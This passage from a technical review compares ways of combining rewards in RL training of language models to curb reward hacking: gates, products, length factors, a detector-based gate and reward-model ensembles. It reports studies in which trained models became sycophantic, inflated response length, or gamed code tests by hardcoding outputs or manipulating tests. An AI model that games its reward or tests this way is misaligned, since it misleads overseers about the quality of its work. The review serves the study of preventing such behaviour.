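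The choice between the sum and the product made little difference on bug fixing, where the model cannot change the tests. There, the discriminator gave higher scores to small edits, like those in human fixes, than to complete rewrites. Suppose small edits pass the tests 60% of the time and have a discriminator score of 0.5, while rewrites pass 65% of the time and have a score of 0.1. The sum gives small edits 1.10 and rewrites 0.75, and the product gives them 0.30 and 0.065. Both rules favor small edits because rewrites pass only slightly more often and have a much lower discriminator score. Damani and colleagues add that the discriminator gives smoother feedback on this task, because edits look more human as they get smaller.

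A product can also help when there is no obvious exploit. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Memory*, trained Qwen3-4B to turn spoken requests into smart-home commands, using what it remembers about the household. Their method, PRISM, has a language model make three yes-or-no judgments:

- r_1 is 1 if the command has the right device, room and settings.
- r_2 is 1 if it keeps the structure of the request, so that "when the washing machine starts" does not become an order to start it.
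- r_3 is 1 if the model avoids storing or using memories when it shouldn't.

The full reward also includes the model's confidence, C, in the type of action it has chosen:

R = 0.3C + 0.7 × r_1 × r_2 × r_3

The reward is a product that equals 0 if the model chooses the wrong type of action. Replacing the product with the sum r_1 + r_2 + r_3 lowered accuracy from 61.95% to 57.33%, or 18 fewer correct answers on the 389 test cases.

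| Type of request | Test cases | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory not needed | 53 | 52.83% | 50.94% |
| Use a memory | 220 | 58.64% | 50.00% |
| Add or delete a memory | 116 | 72.41% | 74.14% |

Nearly all of the loss came from requests that required the model to use a memory. This is consistent with the reward design, since a command for the wrong room can still earn two of the three points under the summed reward. The model trained on the summed reward did better by two cases at adding or deleting memories.

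Guo and colleagues didn't rescale the sum, so its maximum is three times the product's, and C's share of the maximum reward fell from 30% to 12.5%. The smaller share probably doesn't explain the loss in accuracy, because accuracy was still 60.93% when they kept the product and removed C entirely. But raising the weight on C to 0.7 while keeping the product lowered accuracy to 57.84%, so the choice of weight can matter nearly as much as the choice between a product and a sum. The study doesn't measure reward hacking, and its accuracy test favors the product because it counts a command as correct only if the whole command matches the reference.

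None of the five studies tuned the less restrictive reward. Tu and colleagues tried nine gated settings, Lin and colleagues three, and Hu and colleagues two, while Guo and colleagues tried four settings of the product. Apart from Tu and colleagues' soft gate, each team reports only one version of the ungated reward or the sum. Damani and colleagues tried one version of each rule. The results therefore compare a gate or product with an untuned alternative, and a well-chosen weighted sum might have narrowed the gap.

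### When the gate almost never opens

A gated reward, like an all-or-nothing rubric, gives GRPO no learning signal when every response to a prompt fails. An extra reward behind a gate requires even more successful responses before it can have any effect.

A lone correct response in a group of eight gets the same advantage, 2.65, whether its reasoning is excellent or poor. The extra reward can influence training only by ranking correct responses against each other, which requires at least two of them. If each of n responses is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is:

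1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1)

The table shows what this means for groups of eight.

| Chance that a response is correct | Groups with at least one correct | Groups with at least two correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 96.5% |

At a success rate of 1%, the extra reward can affect only about one group in 370, so training is almost the same as training on correctness alone. This is safe, but it doesn't help a developer who added a reward for good reasoning to improve a model that rarely reached the right answer. Length rewards that apply only to correct answers have the same limitation, although a developer may not want brevity at that stage.

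With two responses per prompt, as in the proof experiments, both must be correct. At a success rate of 20%, this happens in 4% of pairs, so the reasoning bonus may have contributed little early in training. Tu and colleagues did not train a model with the same hints and a reward for correctness alone, so their results don't show whether the bonus helped.

The hints probably mattered more because they made correct proofs more common. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved about 21% of the problems without hints and about 30% when given full solutions to the first two questions. If attempts are independent, the share of pairs of attempts with at least one correct proof would rise from 37% to 51%. Training with these hints raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without hints to 45.65%, compared with 30.43% after training without them. This 15-point gain is much larger than the difference between the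 gated and ungated rewards. The content of the hints was important, since hints taken from unrelated problems gave no consistent improvement in tests on three other models.

Other teams also made correct answers more common before using a gate. Lin and colleagues discarded every question that a search agent failed to answer in five attempts. Damani and colleagues first trained their countdown model to imitate demonstrations.

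Another option is to give some reward to wrong answers. The ungated reward in the long-document study did this and outperformed a reward for correctness alone by 3.4 points. This approach is riskier when a model can earn the extra reward without getting closer to a correct answer, as with a reward for brevity.

The search-agent gate described earlier comes from Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Verma advises developers to use partial credit while the reward is stuck at zero, then add a correctness gate if the model later starts exploiting a reward with several parts. This order makes sense because a gate can't give credit until some answers are correct.

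The book is much weaker evidence that gating stops hacking than the controlled comparisons are. It is one practitioner's account of experiments on one or a few GPUs. The gated reward was developed over five versions of the same search agent, so it is hard to separate the gate's effect from that of other changes. Verma also warns that small tests can mislead, citing a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

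None of the controlled studies reports separate results for problems the model almost never solves, so the case for starting with partial credit rests mainly on the arithmetic above.

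## Gates that depend on a learned score

For chat replies, a gate often has to rely on a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. An answer check gives a pass or fail, but a reward model gives a score on a scale, so someone must set the threshold for opening the gate. The score can also be wrong, and training steers the chat model towards responses that the reward model overrates. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that pushing a reward model's score past a certain level often triggers reward hacking and lowers the trained model's win rate. A gate that opens only for high scores may therefore open where the score is least reliable.

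### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tried to avoid the threshold altogether. (They are a different team from the one behind trust-anchored gating.) Their method, GR3, short for group relative reward rescaling, discourages long responses by multiplying the task reward R by a length factor S:

R × S, where S = 1 / (1 + α × ℓ/m)

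Here ℓ is the response's length, m is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.33, the value used for mathematics, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%. S never reaches zero, so a long correct answer always gets some reward. The rule is therefore a one-sided gate, even though it is written as a product.

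When R is 0 or 1, it gives exactly the same rewards as a gated sum that applies a length penalty only to correct answers:

R + (S − 1) if R = 1, and R otherwise

Both rules give 0 for a wrong answer and S for a correct one, since the product is 1 × S and the gated sum is 1 + (S − 1). So on problems with an answer key, GR3 can outperform another gated length penalty only because of the shape of its length term or some other part of the training.

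Li, Lou and colleagues compared GR3 with the gated penalty from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. After 800 steps, the model trained with GR3 scored 88.7% on MATH-500, compared with 87.2% for the model trained on correctness alone. Models trained with the older penalty scored 76.0% with a weight of 0.01 and 60.5% with a weight of 0.2.

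Their explanation is that the older penalty divides differences in length by the group's standard deviation. On easy problems, the responses are all about the same length, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. GR3 divides by the average length, which doesn't shrink towards zero when the responses are similar in length.

GR3 also discards groups in which every response earns the maximum reward. The earlier experiments showed that GRPO can cancel the weight of a length penalty in these groups, so discarding them may explain part of the difference. Li, Lou and colleagues give a related reason for discarding them. They want a correct response of average length to have an advantage of at least zero, which is impossible when every response is correct and the lengths differ. Suppose one response is half the average length and the other is one and a half times the average. They earn 0.858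 and 0.669, for a mean of 0.764. A correct response of average length would earn only 0.752, so training would discourage it.

The choice of α still matters. The table shows the 1.5B model's results at the end of training on mathematics. AIME is a harder competition.

| α | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length factor | 39.6% | 13,054 | 85.6% | 7,138 |
| 0.10 | 43.2% | 10,759 | 88.2% | 3,419 |
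| 0.20 | 45.1% | 10,174 | 88.9% | 2,838 |
| 0.33 | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% | 2,214 |
| 0.50 | 40.5% | 7,923 | 87.1% | 1,705 |
| 1.00 | 34.9% | 6,316 | 83.0% | 848 |

A moderate penalty improved accuracy and shortened responses, but with α = 1, the MATH-500 score fell below the untrained model's 83.9%.

### What a threshold does to a graded score

The equivalence no longer holds when R can take any value between 0 and 1. A gated sum then needs a threshold τ, and the length penalty applies only when R is above it. The table shows the rewards for responses of average length with α = 0.33 and τ = 0.5.

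| Reward model's score | Gated sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Under the gated sum, raising a response's score from 0.49 to 0.51 nearly halves its reward, and the score must reach about 0.74 before the reward returns to its earlier level. A model near the threshold can get more reward by staying just below it or by writing very short responses. With the product, the reward rises steadily with the score.

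Li, Lou and colleagues tested several thresholds in preference training, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the task reward. Every threshold led to a lower task reward than training with no length penalty, while the product matched the task reward from that training. The thresholds also made responses shorter than the starting model's usual length. The researchers blame the sudden change in reward at the threshold.

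This is weaker evidence against thresholds than it appears, because it compares only training curves of the reward model's own score, a proxy rather than a gold score. Reward models often favor long responses, so shorter responses could score lower without being worse.

The explanation is also uncertain because the listed α for chat training is 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than for mathematics. If the threshold runs used this value, a response of average length would lose only about 0.0013 on crossing the threshold, which is too little to reverse the order of two responses unless their scores are nearly identical.

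Such a small α can still affect training because the researchers subtracted a reference response's raw score from each response's raw score and passed the difference through a sigmoid, which flattens as it approaches 1. Raising a response from level with the reference to one point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from six points above to seven adds only 0.0016. Going from average length to twice the average lowers the reward by 0.0013, so length begins to matter only when responses score far above their references. This could explain why responses under GR3 first grew longer and then shortened.

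Final results on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, are better evidence for the product because training used neither benchmark. Only AlpacaEval adjusts its win rate for response length.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, no length factor | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
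| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, no length factor | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Without a length factor, the 4B model's responses more than doubled in length, and its AlpacaEval score fell by 6 points. GR3 prevented both problems. But the table compares GR3 with no length control, not with a weighted sum.

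Li, Lou and colleagues trained with an ungated sum, R + λS, and unlike most of the studies above, they tried more than one weight. Responses shortened quickly and the task reward fell at every value of λ. Lowering λ did not fully solve the problem because they used GRPO's usual standardization, which can cancel the effect of a small weight.

Standardization also limits how well the product weakens the length signal for poor responses. The researchers argue that this weakening is automatic because a change in S alters the reward in proportion to R, and it does occur when a group contains both good and poor responses. But if all eight responses score 0.1, their rewards are 0.1 × S, and the factor of 0.1 cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The shortest response then gets the same advantage as if all eight had scored 1. With an answer key, failures score exactly zero, so length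 doesn't affect their reward, but a reward model rarely gives a score of exactly zero.

### Scaling the reward by a detector's judgment

GR3 uses the reward model's score to set how much length matters, so it can't help when that score is wrong. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) bases the gate on a separate detector instead.

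They first train two models against a fixed reward model. One, called the Hacker, learns to earn high scores without being detected. The other, the Auditor, is a small network that examines the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. Its genuine examples are responses that people preferred, and its exploit examples come from the Hacker. The second stage trains a new model with the Auditor held fixed, using the reward:

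R × A^γ

The exponent γ sets how severe the gate is. At γ = 0, the Auditor has no effect. At higher values, a low A removes more of the reward. This rule has no threshold, but like other multiplicative rules it requires non-negative rewards. Otherwise, with γ = 1, a flagged response with a reward of −2 and A = 0.05 would have its reward raised to −0.1.

The detector, called the Auditor, has information that the reward model's final score lacks. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all with reward scores above 0.85. The average reward was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits, so no threshold on the reward could separate them well. The Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits.

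They tested the gate on three kinds of exploit:

- sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees
- unnecessary length
- code gaming, where a program hardcodes the expected outputs or manipulates the tests

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. All the trained models used PPO, an older training algorithm closely related to GRPO.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Tokens | Code gaming | Code solved |
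|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor gate | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

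The gate removed most of the increase in sycophancy and lowered helpfulness by only 0.6 points. Code gaming fell by about two-thirds but remained well above its original level.

The most informative comparison is with the retrained reward model, which learned from the Hacker's responses but did not gate the reward. It did worse than the gate on every measure in the table, so the examples of exploits explain only part of the gate's improvement.

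None of these comparisons adds the Auditor's judgment to the reward, including the one that averages several reward models. Beigi and colleagues tried additive rules for training the Hacker but not the final model. For the Hacker, R + λ log A produced verified exploits at a rate of 0.71, compared with 0.44 for the product.

Adding λ log A to the reward would have been a serious alternative to multiplying by A. With λ = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, a response with A = 0.05 would lose 1.5, more than the highest possible reward, while a genuine response with A = 0.89 would lose only 0.06. A sum can therefore prevent an exploit's high reward from making up for a low A if the penalty grows steeply enough as A falls. The study shows that the Auditor is useful, but not that multiplication is the best way to use it.

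### How severe the gate should be

Beigi and colleagues varied γ and found that moderate severity both reduced exploitation and improved task performance. The best value was 2 for sycophancy and length, and 3 for code gaming. They then measured how much of the original reward remained at these settings, again for responses with scores above 0.85.

| Exploit | Best γ | Reward kept by genuine responses | Reward kept by exploits |
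|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2 | 81.8% | 6.1% |
| Length | 2 | 78.8% | 5.4% |
| Code gaming | 3 | 80.5% | 7.3% |

As severity rose past its best value, exploitation kept falling, but the gate also began to suppress genuine behavior. The Auditor's average estimates help explain why. The next table shows the share of reward a response keeps at different severities if its A equals the average for its type.

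| Type of response | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, A = 0.89 | 89% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Exploit, A = 0.21 | 21% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the exploit's reward by 17 points and the genuine response's by 10. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers the exploit's reward by less than 1 point, because it is already near zero, but lowers the genuine response's by 14.

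The gate changes the order of genuine responses because A varies among them. The rank correlation between their original and gated rewards was 0.58 for sycophancy, 0.72 for length and 0.75 for code, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. Losing a fifth of the reward would do little harm if every genuine response lost the same share, but the reordering makes it harder to train the model to prefer a good honest answer to a mediocre one. This does no harm if the Auditor's order is the better one, but the Auditor was trained to recognize exploits, not to rank honest answers.

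### When the detector is wrong

A gate on a detector can mistakenly withhold reward from a genuine response or reward an exploit that the detector missed. In the hard-gated rubrics described earlier, withholding reward from genuine responses probably did more harm than the gate did good. Missed exploits matter more as training continues, because the model will repeat any exploit that still earns a reward.

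Beigi and colleagues report two inconsistent sets of figures for the Auditor's accuracy. In the first, its error rates on genuine responses and exploits range from 4.4% to 8.6%. The second gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the Auditor assigns a higher A to a random genuine response than to a random exploit. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The Auditor's AUC was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code.

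For sycophancy, the two error rates were 6.8% and 8.6%. The Auditor would therefore classify both members of a random pair correctly at least 0.932 × 0.914 = 85% of the time. It would also rank those pairs correctly, so the AUC should be at least 0.85, not 0.82. The same calculation gives at least 0.89 for length and code. The two sets of figures probably come from different test data, and the Auditor may be less accurate outside the high-scoring responses used to measure the error rates.

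The Auditor's accuracy has a large effect on how well the gate works. Beigi and colleagues trained four weaker versions of the Auditor by removing parts of its training method or architecture. As the AUC for code fell from 0.84 to 0.71, the rate of code gaming rose from 18.4% to 42.6%, compared with 56.9% without any gate. Using the weakest Auditor therefore removed more than half of the gate's benefit, even though it was still much better than guessing.

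An exploit that the Auditor wasn't trained on has a similar effect. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy had an AUC of 0.58 on code gaming. Using it as the gate reduced gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. Sycophancy and length were more alike, and an Auditor trained on either worked fairly well on the other. A developer who doesn't know which exploit to expect therefore can't assume that an existing detector will catch it.

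The Auditor also stays fixed during the final training, so the model could in principle learn to deceive it. Beigi and colleagues argue that training the Auditor against the Hacker makes this unlikely, and the low exploitation rates on these three tasks support their argument. They acknowledge that the method can miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data. If people preferred confident but false answers, the Auditor would learn to treat such answers as genuine.

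### Withholding reward from unreliable predictions

Drug designers face the same problem when they use learned models to predict the properties of new molecules. A search for high predicted values tends to find molecules unlike any in the training data, where the predictions are least reliable. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, therefore give no reward outside the range in which every predictor is considered reliable:

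R = weighted geometric mean of the predicted properties if s_i ≥ ρ_i for every property i, and R = 0 otherwise

Here s_i is the molecule's similarity to the closest molecule in the training data for property i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ρ_i is the required similarity. The geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and takes a root to return the product to the scores' original scale. The rule combines a hard gate with a kind of product.

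The researchers designed molecules to block EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target, and also optimized them for metabolic stability and the ability to cross cell membranes. Without the gate, the search found molecules that had good predicted properties but differed greatly from both the training data and known EGFR drugs. With the gate, many designs contained a structure characteristic of those drugs.

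The comparison isolates the gate's effect, because both searches optimized the same properties, but it provides no evidence about weighted sums. Much of the evidence is also circular. The researchers judged hacking partly by the similarity measure that controlled the gate, and a search that can earn rewards only near the training data will find molecules there.

The gated search produced gefitinib, an approved EGFR drug, even though the researchers had removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data. This is more independent evidence, but the separate network that generated the molecules had learned from 224,153 known compounds, which may have included gefitinib. No laboratory tests confirmed the predicted properties of the new designs.

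If the thresholds are too strict, the reliable ranges of the three predictors may not overlap, in which case every molecule gets zero reward. The gate offers little protection if they are too loose. Yoshizawa and colleagues considered 80 thresholds for each property, or 512,000 combinations. Their optimization method ran 40 trial searches and balanced strict thresholds against good predicted properties. It selected 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for crossing membranes.

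A hard threshold may have worked better here than in the chat experiments because crossing it raises the reward from zero, whereas in the gated sums that Li, Lou and colleagues compared with GR3, crossing it triggers a length penalty. The molecule search also explored many candidates through a search tree and did not rely on reinforcement learning to update the generator. In *Integrating Pharmacokinetics and Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Approaches in Generative Drug Design*, a generator trained by reinforcement learning had a yes-or-no objective for staying within the predictors' reliable range. More than 40% of its molecules stayed within that range, but in some scenarios that share did not rise during training. The researchers suspect that the yes-or-no signal was too coarse and suggest a continuous measure of distance instead.

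Similarity is also an imperfect sign of reliability, because many pairs of molecules, known as activity cliffs, have nearly the same structure but very different effects. Near an activity cliff, a molecule can pass the similarity test even though its predicted activity is badly wrong. Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest excluding molecules that another model predicts to be near a cliff, but they note that such models are not yet accurate enough to prevent all these errors.

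## The minimum over several reward models

A developer can also check whether a learned score is reliable by training several reward models for the same purpose, called an ensemble, and seeing whether they agree. The models often share the same architecture and training data, and differ only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples.

With K models, a developer can train on the mean of the scores, on their minimum, or on a penalized mean, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

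R = mean − λ × variance of R_1, …, R_K

Some papers call the minimum worst-case optimization and the penalized mean uncertainty-weighted optimization.

The reward models in an ensemble all estimate the same quality, so if one gives a response a high score and another gives it a low one, at least one of them is wrong. Taking the minimum uses the lowest estimate and adds no further requirement for the response to meet. Combining correctness with brevity is different because they are separate qualities, and a response can be high on one and low on the other.

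The mean is an equal-weight sum, which is a sensible starting point here because the developer has no reason to favor one member over another. A tuned sum could instead give more weight to the more accurate members.

### When one model is wrong and when all are

Suppose three reward models score four responses. The scores are made up, and the penalized mean uses λ = 0.5.

| Response | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
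|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Poor, one model overrates it | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Poor, all three overrate it | 0.1 | 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| Good, one model underrates it | 1.0 | 1.1, 1.0, −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.20 |

The mean ranks the second response above the first, because one large error outweighs two accurate scores. The minimum and the penalized mean correct this. But when all three models overrate a poor response by similar amounts, every rule ranks it first, because the penalty is close to zero and even the lowest score is far too high.

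The last row shows a cost of the minimum. A single harsh score puts a good response below a poor one that scores 0.1.

To see why a shared error survives, write each model's score as q + c + u_i, where q is the true quality, c is the error that all the models share and u_i is model i's own error. The three rules then give:

mean: q + c + mean of the u_i

minimum: q + c + smallest u_i

penalized mean: q + c + mean of the u_i − λ × variance of the u_i

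The shared error c passes through all three unchanged. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that it can't be detected from the models' scores alone, because a better response with a smaller shared error would get the same scores. Detecting it requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

They also give a formula for how much averaging helps. If each model's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the variance of the mean's error is:

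σ² × [1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K]

If five reward models each have error variance σ² and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of their scores has error variance 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In one test, averaging four reward models reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. The true figure may be higher than 1.5, because the errors were measured against another learned model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

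### Tests against a gold model

The case for the minimum goes back to Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the gold-model design described earlier, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five smaller proxies of 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. In half of the experiment, they randomly mislabeled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters.

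They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses (up to 12,500 here) and keeps the one with the highest reward, leaving the model unchanged. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO for 3,000 steps.

Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score never fell as n grew when the reward was the minimum or the penalized mean. With the plain mean, it fell when the labels were noisy. All three rules still ended with a higher gold score than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with accurate labels and 75% with noisy ones.

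Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The same improvement can be a large or small percentage depending on where the scale starts. Coste and colleagues also report win rates, which avoid this problem. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a method's response had a higher gold score than the response obtained using a single reward model, so 50% means no improvement. The table shows results with noisy labels and λ = 0.5.

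| Method and reward model size | Mean | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7M | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3B | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The minimum won 58.3% of comparisons with best-of-n sampling and the 44M models, and 57.9% with PPO and the 7M models. So the improvement of about 75% in gold score corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons, and the three rules have nearly the same win rate.

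The mean did clearly worse only under PPO, which can move the model much further from where it started. With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models grew about two and a half times when PPO optimized the mean, but only about 20% with the penalty. This suggests that training on the mean led the model to responses that some reward models overrated and others didn't.

Under PPO without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules, the minimum and the penalized mean, reduced the decline in gold score but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of just 0.01 prevented the decline with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered its final gold score. The main comparison was fair to the mean because Coste and colleagues chose the best KL coefficient for each rule. With noisy labels, that was 0.1 for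 the mean and 0.01 for the others.

The design favors ensembles in one respect, because random mislabeling doesn't push all five models toward overrating long or flattering responses. If human raters consistently preferred such responses, all five models would learn the same bias.

### Results with human preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less favorable conclusion. They also asked whether it matters how an ensemble's members differ. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They compared fine-tune ensembles, whose five reward models share the same pretrained model, with pretrain ensembles, whose five reward models are each built on a different one.

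Reward models with different pretraining were more diverse than those that shared it. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary preference data. But when two 770M models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 55% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't.

Taking the minimum over models like these requires an extra step. Training on preferences fixes only the difference between two responses' scores, so a model could add 5 to its score for every response to a prompt without changing its training loss. That model would then almost never give the lowest score. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

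The next table shows the average gold score of the chosen responses, which comes from a larger reward model, T5-XXL. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (best of 64) and replying helpfully in a dialogue (best of 32).

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tune, mean | Fine-tune, minimum | Pretrain, mean | Pretrain, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | −0.244 | −0.220 | −0.177 | −0.130 | −0.086 |
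| Summaries, 770M | 0.280 | 0.342 | 0.348 | 0.549 | 0.475 |
| Summaries, 3B | 0.585 | 0.695 | 0.638 | 0.831 | 0.735 |
| Dialogue, 220M | 0.600 | 0.635 | 0.604 | 0.691 | 0.624 |
| Dialogue, 770M | 0.730 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.847 | 0.770 |
| Dialogue, 3B | 0.811 | 0.884 | 0.814 | 0.932 | 0.858 |

Every ensemble beat the single model, but the mean beat the minimum in nine of the twelve comparisons. All three exceptions were on summaries and used the smaller reward models. That fits the earlier results, where the conservative rules helped most when noisy labels made the individual models less reliable.

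The mean has a statistical advantage over the minimum. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation σ, the standard deviation is 0.45σ for the mean of their scores and 0.67σ for the minimum, so the minimum is a noisier guide to quality. It can make up for this only if the models disagree more about bad responses than about good ones.

For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues tested the mean minus one standard deviation, a rule similar to the minimum, at several KL strengths. They did not report results for the minimum itself. The table shows gold scores from training with the smallest reward models, where hacking was most severe.

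| Task and KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tune, mean | Fine-tune, mean − SD | Pretrain, mean | Pretrain, mean − SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −1.19 | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Summaries, 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.39 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Summaries, 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| Summaries, 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.77 |
| Dialogue, 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |
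| Dialogue, 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Dialogue, 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| Dialogue, 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

With the weakest KL penalty, every method's gold score was well below its best. Ensembles reduced this drop but did not prevent it, and which reward models were in the ensemble mattered more than how their rewards were combined. On dialogue, when the rewards were averaged, replacing a fine-tune ensemble with a pretrain ensemble raised the gold score from 0.04 to 1.22. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the fine-tune ensemble's score by 0.20 and lowered the pretrain ensemble's by 0.58.

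With the 3B reward models, the gold score for summaries was highest at the weakest KL penalty. It was 1.73 when the reward came from a single model, 2.37 when it was the mean of a pretrain ensemble, and 2.40 when it was that mean minus the standard deviation. These scores may be too high, because T5-XXL, which produced them, was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. A second evaluator, a version of Google's PaLM 2 not trained on those data, showed more cases in which further optimization made responses worse.

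### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific exploits in models trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble, using 770M reward models.

- In dialogue, about half of the replies became lists. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the original post also doubled.
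- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the chance of a factual error but also makes a summary less informative.

The researchers attribute these exploits to how reward models behave far from their training data. The members of an ensemble usually disagree about borderline cases, but reinforcement learning can move the policy past those cases to responses unlike any in the training data, where all the members make the same mistake.

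The minimum would probably not have prevented the long summaries or the missing numbers, because the same changes appeared when the researchers trained on each member alone. It might have limited the lists, because lists reached about half of all replies with only three of the five members. The experiment shows the list exploit only for the mean.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have not settled whether the minimum is better than the mean. Two of them used ensembles as baselines for a new method, so they compare the minimum and the mean only indirectly, by how much worse each performed than the new method.

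Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, proposed EPPO, which penalizes a change in the language model's final layer that they associate with reward hacking. They trained Llama3-8B and used GPT-4 as the judge. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained a reward model with several specialized parts, called experts, then merged the experts into one network. They compared it with ensembles of four reward models based on TinyLlama-1.1B and used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge.

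The table shows the new method's wins minus its losses, in percentage points. A lower number means that the ensemble did better.

| Opponent and test | Mean | Penalized mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPPO, helpfulness | 55 | 49 | 33 |
| EPPO, harmlessness | 55 | 52 | 50 |
| EPPO, AlpacaFarm | 41 | 28 | 22 |
| EPPO, summaries | 32 | 16 | 38 |
| UMM-RM with 4 active experts, AlpacaFarm | −5.3 | 6.9 | 17.4 |
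| UMM-RM with 6 active experts, AlpacaFarm | 4.4 | 10.2 | 16.8 |

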